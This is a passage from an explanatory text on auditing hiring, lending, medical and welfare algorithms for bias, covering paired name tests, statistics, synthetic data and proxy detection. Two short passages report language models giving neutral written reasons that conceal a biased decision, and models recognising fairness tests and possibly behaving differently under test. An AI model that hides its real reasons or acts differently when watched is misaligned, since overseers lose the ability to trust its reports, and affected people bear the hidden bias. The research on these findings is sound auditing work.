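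Consent, good pay and a right to withdraw reduce the burden, as does looking for the cause of a performance gap before collecting more faces. When Xiang and colleagues found that face-matching models did worse on women, they traced the gap to women's more varied hairstyles, which a developer can address without recruiting more people from a particular group. Sharing one good test set also spares people from repeated requests, but the more developers use it, the sooner it loses its value as a test. Computer-generated faces would remove the need to ask people at all, if software processed them the same way as photographs of real people.

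## Altered and synthetic test cases

An auditor who lacks suitable cases can also make them, either by altering a real case or by generating new ones. With altered cases, an auditor can isolate the cause of a difference in treatment more easily than with decision records or recruited volunteers. Real applicants differ in many ways, so a gap between groups could have many causes. In a paired test, the auditor gives the model two versions of one application that differ in a single detail. If the model consistently treats them differently, that detail is the cause.

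### Paired tests of employers

Economists have long used paired tests on human employers. Gao, Jiang and Yan's *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) describes an experiment, published in 2004, in which researchers sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with distinctively white names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively black names.

The experiment with 83,000 fictitious applications mentioned earlier was much larger. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters applied for entry-level jobs at 108 Fortune 500 companies. They chose up to 125 jobs per company, each in a different county, so that no single manager or branch could decide the result. They sent each job four pairs of applications, each pair with one distinctively black name and one distinctively white name. They also randomly varied the applicants'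 sex, age and other characteristics.

Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. A black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, about 9% of the rate for black applicants. This gap varied widely between companies, and the worst fifth accounted for nearly half of the contacts that black applicants lost. After correcting for multiple tests, Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against black applicants, and expected no more than one or two of these to be errors. Employers contacted men and women equally often on average, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

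Bommasani and colleagues point out that this kind of experiment cannot isolate the role of an algorithm. It shows how an employer responds, but not whether a person or a program made the decision. To isolate that role, an auditor has to test the model directly.

### Moving the test to a model

The auditor proceeds in five steps:

1. Choose a case, such as a résumé and a job advertisement, and fix everything the model will see.
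2. Write two versions that differ only in a cue to a protected attribute, such as the applicant's name. Use many names per group, so that no single name decides the result.
3. Submit each version in a separate request, unless the real system compares applicants side by side.
4. Compare the two outputs.
5. Repeat with many cases.

Changing only the name on a résumé gives a cleaner comparison when testing a model than when testing human employers. An employer who received the same résumé twice under different names would become suspicious, so field experiments have to vary other details too. A model without memory between requests can judge the two versions independently. Testing a model is also cheap. For *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) paid commercial providers about $15 for 37,440 answers.

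However, it is easy to fail to keep the case fixed. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) reworded their instructions for a subset of job applications in which black names happened to appear on weaker applications. Black names appeared to receive a penalty of 0.32 points on a five-point scale, but the difference shrank to 0.01 when the researchers compared names on the same applications.

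### McNemar's test

Suppose a hiring model judges 1,000 résumés in two versions, A with a man's name and B with a woman's.

| | Version B selected | Version B rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Version A selected | 440 | 60 |
| Version A rejected | 30 | 470 |

In 910 pairs the model made the same decision twice, so these pairs say nothing about which version it favours. McNemar's test uses only the other 90. If b pairs favour only version A and c pairs favour only version B, the statistic is

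(b − c)² / (b + c) = (60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 10.

If the name made no difference, each of the 90 pairs would be as likely to favour one version as the other. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 60 to 30 would then be about 0.002. Some auditors, including Gao and colleagues, subtract 1 from the difference before squaring it, to correct for the counts being whole numbers. This gives 9.3 and almost the same probability.

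The model selected 500 men and 470 women, a gap of three percentage points. The 95% interval for the gap is

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n,

where n is the number of pairs. It runs from 1.1 to 4.9 points. The pooled z-test, which would treat the 2,000 decisions as if they concerned unrelated people, gives a z of only 1.3 and would miss the gap. Pairing removes the differences between résumés, which are usually much larger than the effect of a name.

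Like z, the statistic does not measure the size of the gap. With the same 60 and 30 pairs in a test of 10,000 pairs, the statistic would be the same, but the gap would be only 0.3 percentage points. For numerical outputs such as salaries, the auditor calculates the difference within each pair and tests whether the average difference is zero.

Many pairs made from a few cases provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they share the peculiarities of those cases. Young and Matthews wrote six cases of their own for part of their audit and treated each as one observation. Even if all six had shown a difference in the same direction, the p-value could not have fallen below 2/64, or about 0.03, which is too high to remain significant after a correction for multiple tests.

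### Identical inputs, different answers

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so they can give different answers to the same input. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, published in July 2026, documents this in two commercial hiring products. The campaign group posted ten identical advertisements for a legal officer on a platform called Talenteria and sent the same CV to each. The scores ranged from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10, and for a technologist's CV they ranged from 1.9 to 3.3. On the other platform, Manatal, eight of ten identical CVs got the same score, but one CV written by ChatGPT scored 55% on some attempts and 78% on others.

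According to the group's *Technical Annex* (2026), employers on Talenteria could have the system automatically reject applicants who scored below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 6, the same legal officer could pass or fail by chance. Talenteria (2026) replied that some variability is possible and that human reviewers may also weigh the same CV differently. The company has since switched to a newer model, so current scores may vary more or less than those in the trial.

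An auditor who sent Talenteria one CV with a white name and one with a black name could easily have mistaken this variation for discrimination. If the scores follow a bell curve, a range of 1.73 points among ten scores suggests a standard deviation of about 0.56. The scores of two identical CVs would then differ by at least 1.6 points about one time in twenty. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of 0.3 points for this CV, the auditor would need to submit each version about 55 times.

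The auditor should therefore run identical inputs repeatedly before changing any names. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) did this in *Instability Floors* with a language model that assesses fictional patients, orders tests and prescribes drugs. They ran 16 cases ten times each. Two runs of the same case led to different decisions 8.7% of the time on average, ranging from 2.2% for transfers to intensive care to 17.9% for caution about controlled drugs. Averages for six models ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. The temperature setting controls how random a model's output is. Lowering it to zero removed the variation in three of four models that the researchers ran on their own machines, but a model on a provider's servers still gave different answers between runs.

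Such variation makes the flip rate, the share of pairs in which the decision changes, hard to interpret. If a model selects version A with probability p_A and version B with probability p_B, then

expected flip rate = average rate of disagreement between identical runs + (p_A − p_B)².

Suppose a model gives version A of a test case a favorable decision 50% of the time and version B 40% of the time. Two runs of version A disagree 50% of the time and two runs of version B 48% of the time, an average of 49%. The flip rate, which is how often a run of A and a run of B disagree, is 50%. The ten-point disadvantage raises the flip rate only one point above the 49% average, so an auditor who compared the two figures might wrongly conclude that the model was fair.

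McNemar's test handles this much better because it accounts for direction. In 1,000 such pairs, about 300 would favour only A and 200 only B, which gives a statistic of 20. Random variation adds pairs equally to both sides, so it doesn't cause extra false alarms, but it makes a small gap harder to detect. The auditor still needs repeated runs to tell whether the cue affected a particular case.

### Four paired audits of language models

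Gao and colleagues asked 14 models whether to invite fictitious candidates to a phone interview. They wrote four pairs of profiles for each of about 6,000 real US job advertisements, giving 24,024 pairs per model. The profiles in a pair were identical except that one had a distinctively black name and the other a distinctively white name. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, recommended inviting only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the black candidate in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. Nine of the 13 newer models recommended candidates with black names more often, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and seven of these results remained statistically significant after a correction for testing 14 models. The other four showed no clear gap.

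The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of the 12 newer models tested favoured women, by 0.2 to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues conclude that bias has reversed between generations of models. The evidence about the newer models is strong, but the claim about the older generation is weaker because it rests on one model.

Another hiring audit found that models estimated higher salaries for men. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, took 2,484 anonymous résumés and wrote 12 versions of each, one for every combination of two sexes and six ethnic groups. Work history, education and skills stayed the same. The researchers changed the name, the title (Mr, Mrs or Ms), the pronouns and a line about affiliations. They also described men with words such as "decisive" and women with words such as "empathetic". Five models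 then estimated a salary, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. For every model and role, the average estimate was higher for men, by 0.98% to 2.82%, or $756 to $2,715 a year.

To separate the causes, Keita and colleagues combined male names with the "female" wording and female names with the "male" wording on 300 résumés. The "male" wording raised estimates by 1.0% to 2.9% for all four models in both roles, ordinary recruiter and senior expert. With the wording held fixed, a man's name, title and pronouns raised the recruiter's estimate by 1.2% to 1.5% in three of the four models, but clearly affected the senior expert's estimate in only one model. Much of the original gap therefore came from how the résumé described the candidate. An employer could argue that phrases such as "technical lead", which appeared only in men's versions, are relevant to pay, even though people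 may describe men and women differently.

Vohra and Ravikiran found no clear bias in five models released more recently, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They attached 40 names to each of 12 job applications, 12 loan applications and 12 emergency patients, and sent the models 40,726 requests. The models rated the cases, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked cases against each other. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. In hiring, applications with black names scored 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale than those with white names, and the shortlisting rates differed by 0.2 percentage points. In the rankings, being listed first moved a candidate up 0.11 places, an effect at least as large as that of race or sex.

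A result like this is informative only if the audit could have found a gap if one existed. The researchers checked this by adding artificial disparities to the rankings of patients. When they added a disparity of 0.50 places, they measured 0.48, but they could not reliably distinguish disparities of 0.05 or 0.10 places from zero.

Young and Matthews also found little difference by race or sex in medicine. They tested 17 models, some with several settings, on 56 descriptions of patients in pain and varied the patient's race and sex through a stated label or a name. None of 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The pain ratings were precise enough to rule out an average difference of one point on a ten-point scale, but the first part of the study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid recommendations. The choice of model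 affected the answers far more than the patient's race or sex did. Depending on the model and its settings, the models recommended the higher opioid dose for a white man in 6% to 93% of answers.

### Why the results point in different directions

Two other audits varied the setting or the form of the question. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, began with simple hiring tests in which an instruction to avoid bias left almost no gap between groups. They then added details such as the company's name, a description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of black or female candidates. The models justified these decisions in neutral terms, so the bias did not show in their written reasons. Lukk (2026),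 in *FairFund-Bench*, gave 14 models requests for charitable aid. The models favoured minority names when they rated requests one at a time but placed some minority groups lower when they ranked requests side by side.

| Audit | Task | Main cue | Favoured group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Invite to a phone interview? | Name | White and male in the 2023 model, mostly black and female in newer ones |
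| Keita and colleagues | Estimate a salary | Name, pronouns and wording | Male |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Rate, decide or rank | Name | None clearly |
| Karvonen and Marks | Invite to an interview, given company details? | Name or college | Black and female |
| Lukk | Rate or rank requests, or divide money | Name | Minorities in ratings, not in rankings |

The age of the model explains part of the disagreement, since the older GPT-3.5 favoured men in both hiring audits that included it. But age does not explain the results for DeepSeek's models. One favoured women by 2.1 percentage points in interview decisions, while the one in the salary audit gave men 1.5% more based only on the name, title and pronouns. The versions may differ, but the task is a more likely explanation. A salary estimate is partly a prediction of what someone would earn, and women earn less in the real labour market. An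 interview decision looks more like a question of fairness, which developers train models to handle carefully. Lukk describes an earlier study consistent with this explanation, in which the same two models preferred women when choosing between candidates but assigned them lower salaries. But the models saw several candidates together in the first task and only one at a time in the second, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of the task.

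Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four applications that were identical except for the names and asked what the request was for. The models' answers identified it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The models also ranked the four applications equally every time. In Lukk's audit, models divided $10,000 among several requests. The racial gap was $36 when the requests were otherwise identical and $121 when they also differed in content, which made the test less obvious.

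But disguising a test does not always reveal a gap. Vohra and Ravikiran also had models rank applications of varying quality, which the models rarely described as a test of fairness, and still found no penalty. They did not find Lukk's reversal between ratings and rankings in hiring, lending or medicine either. When they reran Lukk's requests, both results pointed in the same directions as Lukk's, but could have been due to chance. So it is unclear whether the reversal happens outside charitable aid.

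The choice of cases may also affect the results. Qwen3.5 favoured black names by 1.0 point in Gao and colleagues' audit, but it was one of the five models in which Vohra and Ravikiran found no clear overall gap. A name can change a yes-or-no decision only if the case is close to the decision threshold, and 12 job applications may include few such cases.

So many factors can affect the results that a general finding about language models is weak evidence about a particular employer's system. The auditor has to test the model, instructions and task that the employer uses.

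### What a changed name can show

Besides race and sex, a name can suggest class, because some names are more common in poorer families, and age, because some were fashionable decades ago. Kline and colleagues found that applicants whose graduation dates implied an age over 40 had a contact rate 0.6 percentage points lower, so a hint of age can affect the result. An auditor can reduce the problem by choosing names that were popular in the same years among parents with similar education. Comparing two sets of white names that suggest different social classes also shows how strongly the model responds to class. If a model marks down a name because it sounds poor, black people with that name are still worse off, so knowing whether the model responds to race or class matters more for choosing a remedy than for judging the harm.

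A model may also fail to recognise the group the auditor intended. When Keita and colleagues asked models to identify the ethnic group in their résumés, the models recognised the Arab, Asian, black and Hispanic versions almost every time. They recognised only 48% of the Native American versions and 8% of the white ones, and mostly answered that they could not tell when they failed. Differences between groups in that audit may therefore partly reflect how clear the cues were.

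The conclusion of an audit can depend on which cue signals the user's race. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They signalled race through a first name, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label, and measured how each cue changed the answers compared with requests without any cue. The changes were very similar for black and white users with the same type of cue (a correlation of 0.98), but less similar for users of the same race with different types of cue (0.66). In legal advice from GPT-5.2, some cues suggested a bias in favour of black users and others a bias against them. An auditor should therefore test the cues that the real system will see, and report the results for each one separately.

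A deeper objection to name tests is that changing a name does not change a person's race. Race can also affect where people grow up, which schools they attend and which jobs employers offer them, and a name test leaves those details of the résumé unchanged. A tool that marks down a postcode or a college can therefore pass a name test and still put black applicants at a disadvantage. Karvonen and Marks found that models could become biased when an anonymous résumé mentioned a historically black institution, such as Morehouse College, instead of a mostly white one. The pymetrics models never received applicants' names, so a name test could not have found the adverse impact that appeared in the company's records.

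The paired test measures only whether the cue itself changes the decision. This matters in law because, as Kline and colleagues note, an employer whose decision depends on an applicant's perceived race has engaged in disparate treatment, which Title VII prohibits whatever the motive. Decision records can reveal disadvantages that arise in other ways, so an auditor with access to both kinds of evidence should use both.

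### Generated faces

A photograph has no name to change, and an auditor cannot photograph the same person with a different skin tone. Software can generate such pairs. A face generator is a model that has learned from many photographs to turn a list of numbers into a realistic face. Small changes to the numbers produce small changes in the face, which the auditor can use as follows:

1. Generate many faces and ask people to rate each one's skin tone, hair length, age and other features.
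2. Find the change in the numbers that makes skin look darker, and remove any part of it that also alters the other rated features.
3. Apply the change to one face in several steps, to create a series from light to dark.
4. Ask people to rate the new faces, to check that only skin tone has changed.
5. Run the audited software on the series and see where its answers change.

Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues developed this method in *Towards Causal Benchmarking of Bias in Face Analysis Algorithms* (2020) and tested it on software that labels faces as male or female. They checked the results against those of the usual method, which compares error rates between groups of real photographs. Errors appeared to depend on sex and skin colour in the real photographs, but on sex, hair length, age and facial hair in the generated faces.

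Both results can be right. Suppose the software often mistakes women with short hair for men, and the darker-skinned women in the photographs have short hair more often than the lighter-skinned women. The software will then make more errors on darker-skinned women, even if skin colour itself has no effect. Testing on real photographs shows which groups the software gets wrong most often. Developers can then use generated faces to find out what to fix. One entrant in a bias bounty, an open contest for outsiders, used generated faces for much the same purpose.

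The generator can introduce biases. If few people with dark skin appear in its training photographs, it may draw them badly, and the software may then fail because of those flaws. If most of those people had short hair, making the skin darker may also shorten the hair. Human raters can catch such changes, but only in the features they are asked about. An auditor should therefore also run the software on photographs of real people. Generated faces are most useful for testing explanations of a gap already found with real photographs, and much less reliable for estimating the gap's size.

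### Artificial records

Artificial records can stand in for confidential ones, such as welfare files or medical histories. A program learns the patterns in the real records, including how often certain characteristics occur together, and then generates records of people who do not exist. An outside auditor can run the audited model on these without seeing anyone's file. For extra protection, the program can add random noise as it learns, so that no single person's record has much influence on the artificial ones. EU law gives companies a reason to try artificial records before they use sensitive data to detect bias.

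In *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2025), Yuan and Wang compared fairness measures on real and synthetic versions of three well-known research datasets, covering income, reoffending and diabetes. They concluded that the synthetic records allowed meaningful audits while protecting privacy, although the measures did not always match. These results may not hold for a city's welfare files, which may contain rarer and more complicated patterns.

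Synthetic records can hide a disparity if the generator doesn't reproduce how traits are connected. Suppose a hiring tool rejects everyone who has taken a career break of more than a year, and 30% of women and 10% of men have done so. The tool selects 70% of the women and 90% of the men, an impact ratio of 0.78. Now suppose the generator reproduces the overall share of people with a career break, 20%, but not its connection with sex. In the synthetic records, the tool selects 80% of both groups, and the impact ratio is 1. A better generator would preserve this connection but might still miss a pattern in a smaller group, such as women over 45. Added noise hides patterns in small groups first.

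Error rates depend even more on the generator, because it also creates the outcomes and copies any bias in the recorded ones. The audited party can calculate a few summary figures from the real records, such as selection rates for the main groups, for the auditor to compare with those from the artificial records. The real model also has to score the artificial people, unlike in the New York audit, which used random scores.

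### Making artificial cases realistic

Auditors often use language models to write test cases, which can bring the models' habits into the test. Young and Matthews drafted their six pain cases with Claude and had no clinician review them, and one of the models they tested was also a version of Claude. They reduced the risk by adding 50 cases designed by a clinical expert, and found no significant differences on those either. Tonneau and colleagues used a language model to translate requests into African American English, then had a native speaker check the results. Lukk avoided the problem by writing all 75 templates by hand, using 1.3 million real fundraising appeals as a guide to length and content.

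Even well-written cases can lack details that affect a decision, as the company descriptions in Karvonen and Marks' audit did. An auditor with access to the model and its records can avoid much of this problem by altering real cases. For a hiring tool, the auditor could take last year's applications, change only the names and run them again, repeating each version several times if the answers vary. This test covers the mix of applicants the employer actually receives and shows how many were close enough to the cut-off for a different name to change the outcome. Because the records are confidential, the employer may have to run the test itself, as Amsterdam did.

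## Examining the training data for proxies and skewed labels

A paired test can show that a model reacts to a name or a college, but not how it learned to. An auditor with access to the training data can look for the source by checking which people appear in the data, what the labels measure, and which features reveal a protected attribute.

### Who appears in the data

The simplest check compares each group's share of the training data with its share of the people the model will be used on. From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model to choose welfare recipients for investigation. According to Rainforest Journalism Fund, the model was trained on 12,707 earlier investigations. People under 27 made up 6.93% of the city's recipients, so a representative sample of that size would have included about 880 of them. Lighthouse Reports found only 52, far too few to be due to chance.

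Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025), in *Fairness is in the details*, describe a summary figure for such shortfalls, the diversity loss:

diversity loss = 1 − (the lowest ratio, across all groups, of actual share to target share).

Diversity loss is 0 when every group has its target share and close to 1 when some group is almost absent. For Rotterdam's under-27s the ratio is 0.41/6.93, or 0.06, so the diversity loss is at least 0.94. The loss depends only on the worst-represented group, so an auditor should also list the other groups.

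A group can make up the right share of the data and still have too few examples of one outcome. If the data include 1,000 older women, only eight of whom broke the rules, the model has only eight examples of rule-breaking by older women to learn from. It is therefore better to count the cases for each combination of group and label.

The way people were selected for the data can also skew it. Rotterdam combined random checks with anonymous tips and "theme" investigations, which might cover all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. About half of the people in the data had broken a rule, compared with about 21% in a random sample. Suppose that tips uncover a violation 60% of the time and theme investigations 30% of the time. If 80% of the women in the data come from tips and 80% of the men from theme investigations, the recorded violation rate is 54% for women and 36% for men, even if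 both sexes break the rules equally often. A model trained on this data will rate women as higher risk. Lighthouse Reports thought such an effect very likely but could not tell which groups it had harmed. If the records show why the city investigated each person, an auditor can avoid the problem by comparing groups within the random checks alone.

### What the labels measure

A representative sample doesn't help if the label is a poor measure of what the developer wants to predict. Amsterdam's labels, for example, recorded caseworkers' opinions. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examines the best-known case, a commercial model that helps US hospitals choose patients for programmes with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type score roughly 200 million Americans a year.

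The researchers had the model's inputs, scores and later outcomes for 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients of one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores and asked doctors to consider others in the top 45%. Although the model did not use race, black patients at the threshold for the top 3% had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. At the same score, black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes.

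The cause was the label. The model predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. Sicker people do, but black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to research on two likely reasons: poverty makes it harder to get to a doctor even with insurance, and many black patients trust doctors less or get worse treatment from them.

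A test that used the model's own label, cost, would have missed this skew. At the median score, black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995, so the score was well calibrated for cost. To find a skewed label, an auditor needs a second measure of the outcome, in this case health, and has to check whether groups with the same score have the same average on that measure.

The researchers then trained new models on the same patients' data with different labels and tested them on a held-out third of the data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The second model was worse at finding expensive patients, since its top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the first. Because only the label changed, the difference in black patients' share is strong evidence that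 the label caused much of the gap.

The study's better-known estimate is that the black share of automatically selected patients would rise from 17.7% to 46.5% without the bias. This larger figure comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker black patients below it, using illnesses that the hospital recorded after the model had made its prediction. No developer has that information in advance, so 26.7% is a more realistic guide to what a new label can achieve. Even chronic conditions are an imperfect label, because a doctor has to diagnose them. Black patients made fewer outpatient visits, so their records may omit more of their illnesses.

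Doctors did little to correct the model. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were black, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients had been chosen at random from those with similar scores.

The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined predicted costs with predicted health. This reduced the bias by 86% according to Chicago Booth, or 84% according to PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow up care in hospitals is racially biased*. Both figures come from a trial of a revised model and don't measure changes in how hospitals treat patients.

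The health-cost case has since changed how people check medical models. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* asks whether the prediction target is an appropriate stand-in for patients' outcomes or needs. *Guiding principles to address the impact of algorithm bias* defines an unbiased algorithm as one that gives the same score only to patients with the same basic needs. A 2025 study, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, tries to find skewed labels before anyone builds the full model by measuring how readily a model learns each group's data under different labels. In the health-cost case, the method needed 1,024 records, 3% of those available, to identify the label with the least bias. But the auditor must already have a better label to compare, and many organisations have never collected one.

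### Features that reveal the group

The health-care model never received patients' race, and the pymetrics hiring models produced racial gaps without any demographic inputs. Other features may therefore reveal a protected attribute even when it is left out. Auditors usually start by measuring how strongly each feature on its own correlates with the attribute. This finds obvious proxies such as postcodes but misses combinations of features that together predict it.

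Suppose an employer has 400 staff at two sites, working two shifts.

| | Day shift | Night shift |
|---|---|---|
| North site | 90 women, 10 men | 10 women, 90 men |
| South site | 10 women, 90 men | 90 women, 10 men |

Each site has 100 women and 100 men, and so does each shift, so neither feature alone helps predict a worker's sex. But someone who knows both can guess it correctly 90% of the time.

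Several weak proxies can also combine into a stronger one, so an auditor who checks features one at a time may dismiss them as harmless. Suppose each feature matches a person's sex 60% of the time, and the features are independent of one another among people of the same sex. Guessing the sex that most of the features indicate is then correct 75% of the time with 11 features and 98% of the time with 101.

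To catch both problems, the auditor can train a classifier to predict the protected attribute from everything else:

1. Take the training data, with each person's group known or estimated, and remove the protected attribute from the features.
2. Train the classifier on part of the data and test it on the rest.
3. Compare its accuracy with that of always guessing the largest group, or compute the AUC, which is 0.5 if the features contain no usable information.
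4. Shuffle one feature or set of features at a time and see how much the predictions deteriorate, to find where the information comes from.

The classifier must be able to learn combinations of features. In the staff example, a linear model that adds up points for site and shift would do no better than a coin toss. A poor result shows only that this classifier could not find the group, so the auditor should try several classifiers.

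With enough features, almost any protected attribute can be predicted from the training data, so a ban on data that allows this would exclude most machine learning. An auditor who finds that an attribute is predictable still has to find out whether the model uses that information.

### Whether the model uses a proxy

*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) proposes a two-part test for an auditor who can read the model's code. The test breaks the model into intermediate steps, such as checking whether the applicant's postcode is one of two specified postcodes. A step counts as proxy use if its result is strongly associated with the protected attribute and influences the model's output.

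They measure association with entropy, H, which expresses uncertainty in bits. If X is the result of the step and Z the protected attribute, then

association = 1 − ( H(X | Z) + H(Z | X) ) / H(X, Z),

where H(X | Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Z is known. The measure runs from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one, and it works in both directions: the step must predict the group and the group must predict the step.

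Imagine four equally common postcodes, two entirely white and two entirely black. A step that asks whether an applicant lives in one of the two white postcodes scores 1. A step that picks out one white and one black postcode, perhaps because both are suburbs, scores 0. The full postcode scores 0.5, because it reveals race, but race only narrows the postcode to two. This scoring lets a bank use location for reasons unrelated to race. However, a score that looks low can still indicate a strong proxy, as in the staff example, where site and shift together identify a worker's sex 90% of the time but score only 0.36.

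To measure influence, the auditor interferes with the step:

1. Pick two people at random and record the model's decision on the first.
2. Run the model on the first person again, but replace the result of the intermediate step with the second person's result.
3. Repeat with many pairs. The influence is the share of pairs in which the decision changes.

If the bank lends to everyone in the white postcodes and no one else, and half of the applicants live there, the influence is 0.5. The other half of the swaps change nothing because both people live in the same type of area.

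Checking for proxies can reveal discrimination that doesn't show up in decision records. Datta and colleagues imagine a bank that disguises its use of race by also offering loans to people unlikely to accept them. Suppose half of each group is keen to borrow, and the bank approves only the keen applicants from white postcodes and only the reluctant ones from black postcodes. It approves 50% of each group, so the impact ratio is 1, even though no keen black applicant gets a loan. The postcode step still has an association of 1 with race and an influence of 0.5 on the decision.

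The researchers applied the test to a decision tree that predicted high incomes, as a bank might do to approve loans. The tree used about 48,000 census records with the column for sex removed. Its first question was about relationship status, whose possible values included "husband" and "wife". In a tree trained on Japanese credit applications, the step most associated with sex was whether the applicant had a job. A bank might reasonably defend using employment status, but people have to make that judgement because the test does not assess whether a step is justified.

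The method can miss a proxy made up of many separate terms that each have little influence. A company can also evade it by rewriting the code so that no single step looks suspicious. The researchers tried the method only on small models and left large neural networks to future work.

### Why removing a proxy can fail

Deleting a proxy often leaves the same information elsewhere in the data. If an auditor removes ten of the 101 weak clues above, the other 91 still identify a person's sex 97% of the time, and a retrained model can use them instead.

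Deletion can also remove useful information. In some populations, having a job is associated with sex, but it also affects whether a person can repay a loan. Datta and colleagues' repair method replaces part of the model with a constant, choosing the replacement that reduces accuracy least. In the census tree, it left the question about relationship status in place and deleted a question about education further down one branch, which brought the proxy's influence below the permitted limit. They note that it would have been better to remove the information about sex from the relationship feature, for example by merging "husband" and "wife" into "married". This keeps any information about income that marriage provides.

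Removing a feature may widen a gap between groups if that feature was offsetting another. Suppose a model lowers women's scores for career breaks but raises them for better exam results. Removing the exam results because they correlate with sex would leave women worse off.

### Race in medical images

An image may have no proxy feature to delete. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans. The AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99 for X-rays and 0.81 for mammograms, although radiologists know of no way to see race in such images. Predicting race from body mass index gave an AUC of only 0.55, and predicting it from the patient's diseases gave 0.61, so neither could explain the result. The networks still recognised race after the researchers filtered the images so heavily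 that they no longer looked like X-rays.

A common check for whether a disease model uses race is to train a small classifier to predict race from the model's internal representation. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) reports that success in this check is not enough to establish that the model uses race for its diagnoses. Some of the differences in error rates between groups also shrank when the researchers corrected for differences in age and disease between the patients in the test data.

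*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study of X-rays, skin images and eye scans, found stronger evidence that models use demographic information. Models that encoded this information more strongly tended to have larger fairness gaps. Training methods that suppressed it closed the gaps on data from the same hospitals, but the fairest models there were often not the fairest on data from other hospitals. A hospital that buys a corrected model therefore has to test it on its own patients.

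### Rotterdam's welfare model

For Rotterdam, Lighthouse Reports had both the model and its training data, so it could study them together. The city gave the journalists the code and the trained model but refused to release the training data, sending charts of each feature instead. However, it had mistakenly included the individual records, without names or postcodes, in the file containing the charts. The journalists decided that the public interest justified using them.

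The model scored about 30,000 recipients on 315 features, including age, sex, neighbourhood, language skills, relationship history and caseworkers' opinions, some about a person's appearance. It consisted of 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions and built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Each year the city investigated roughly the 1,000 highest-scoring recipients. Some investigations involved only a document check, while others included home visits.

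The journalists tested every feature in two ways, counting the top 10% of scores as high-risk. They first compared real groups, such as the men and women in the data. Then they scored copies of the whole dataset that differed in one characteristic, such as one copy with everyone recorded as a man and another with everyone recorded as a woman. Changing one feature often meant changing others, since someone with two children must also be recorded as a parent. They found more than 130 such rules in the code and the data.

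| Comparison | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Poor or good Dutch | Altered copies | 2.2 times as likely to be high-risk |
| Women or men | Altered copies | 1.25 times as likely |
| Parents | Real groups | Over-represented by a factor of 1.7 |
| Parents of one child | Altered copies | Over-represented by a factor of 1.09 |

The two results for parents show why both tests are useful. Parents were much more likely than others to get a high score, but mostly because of things that go with parenthood, such as a past relationship. Women's real scores were only 0.01 higher than men's on average, but changing only sex from male to female raised the score by almost 0.02, so other features must have partly offset the penalty for being a woman.

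Age had the largest effect. It could move the average score by 0.109, and younger people scored higher. In the city's own evaluation, age was nearly three times as important as any other feature. The training data included only 52 people under 27, so the model's scores for that group were based on little evidence.

Language was the strongest proxy for ethnicity that the journalists found, and about 20 features covered it. Deleting those features would not have removed all the information about language. People who had not passed the city's language requirement often had a note that they were unlikely to find work soon, and appointment records also showed whether someone had passed.

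In the most striking result, the model rated more than five times as many people high-risk when everyone in the data was given the characteristics of a migrant mother as when everyone was given those of a single Dutch man. But the journalists had built these profiles from features they already knew would raise or lower the score, so the figure shows how large a difference the model could produce, not the average gap between migrant mothers and other recipients. Some altered records may also describe very rare kinds of people, such as a 65-year-old with a small child.

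The journalists repeated their tests on artificial records and mostly got similar results. But men were slightly more likely than women to be high-risk in the artificial records, whereas women were more likely to be high-risk in the real ones. An auditor with only the artificial records would have got the direction of the gap wrong.

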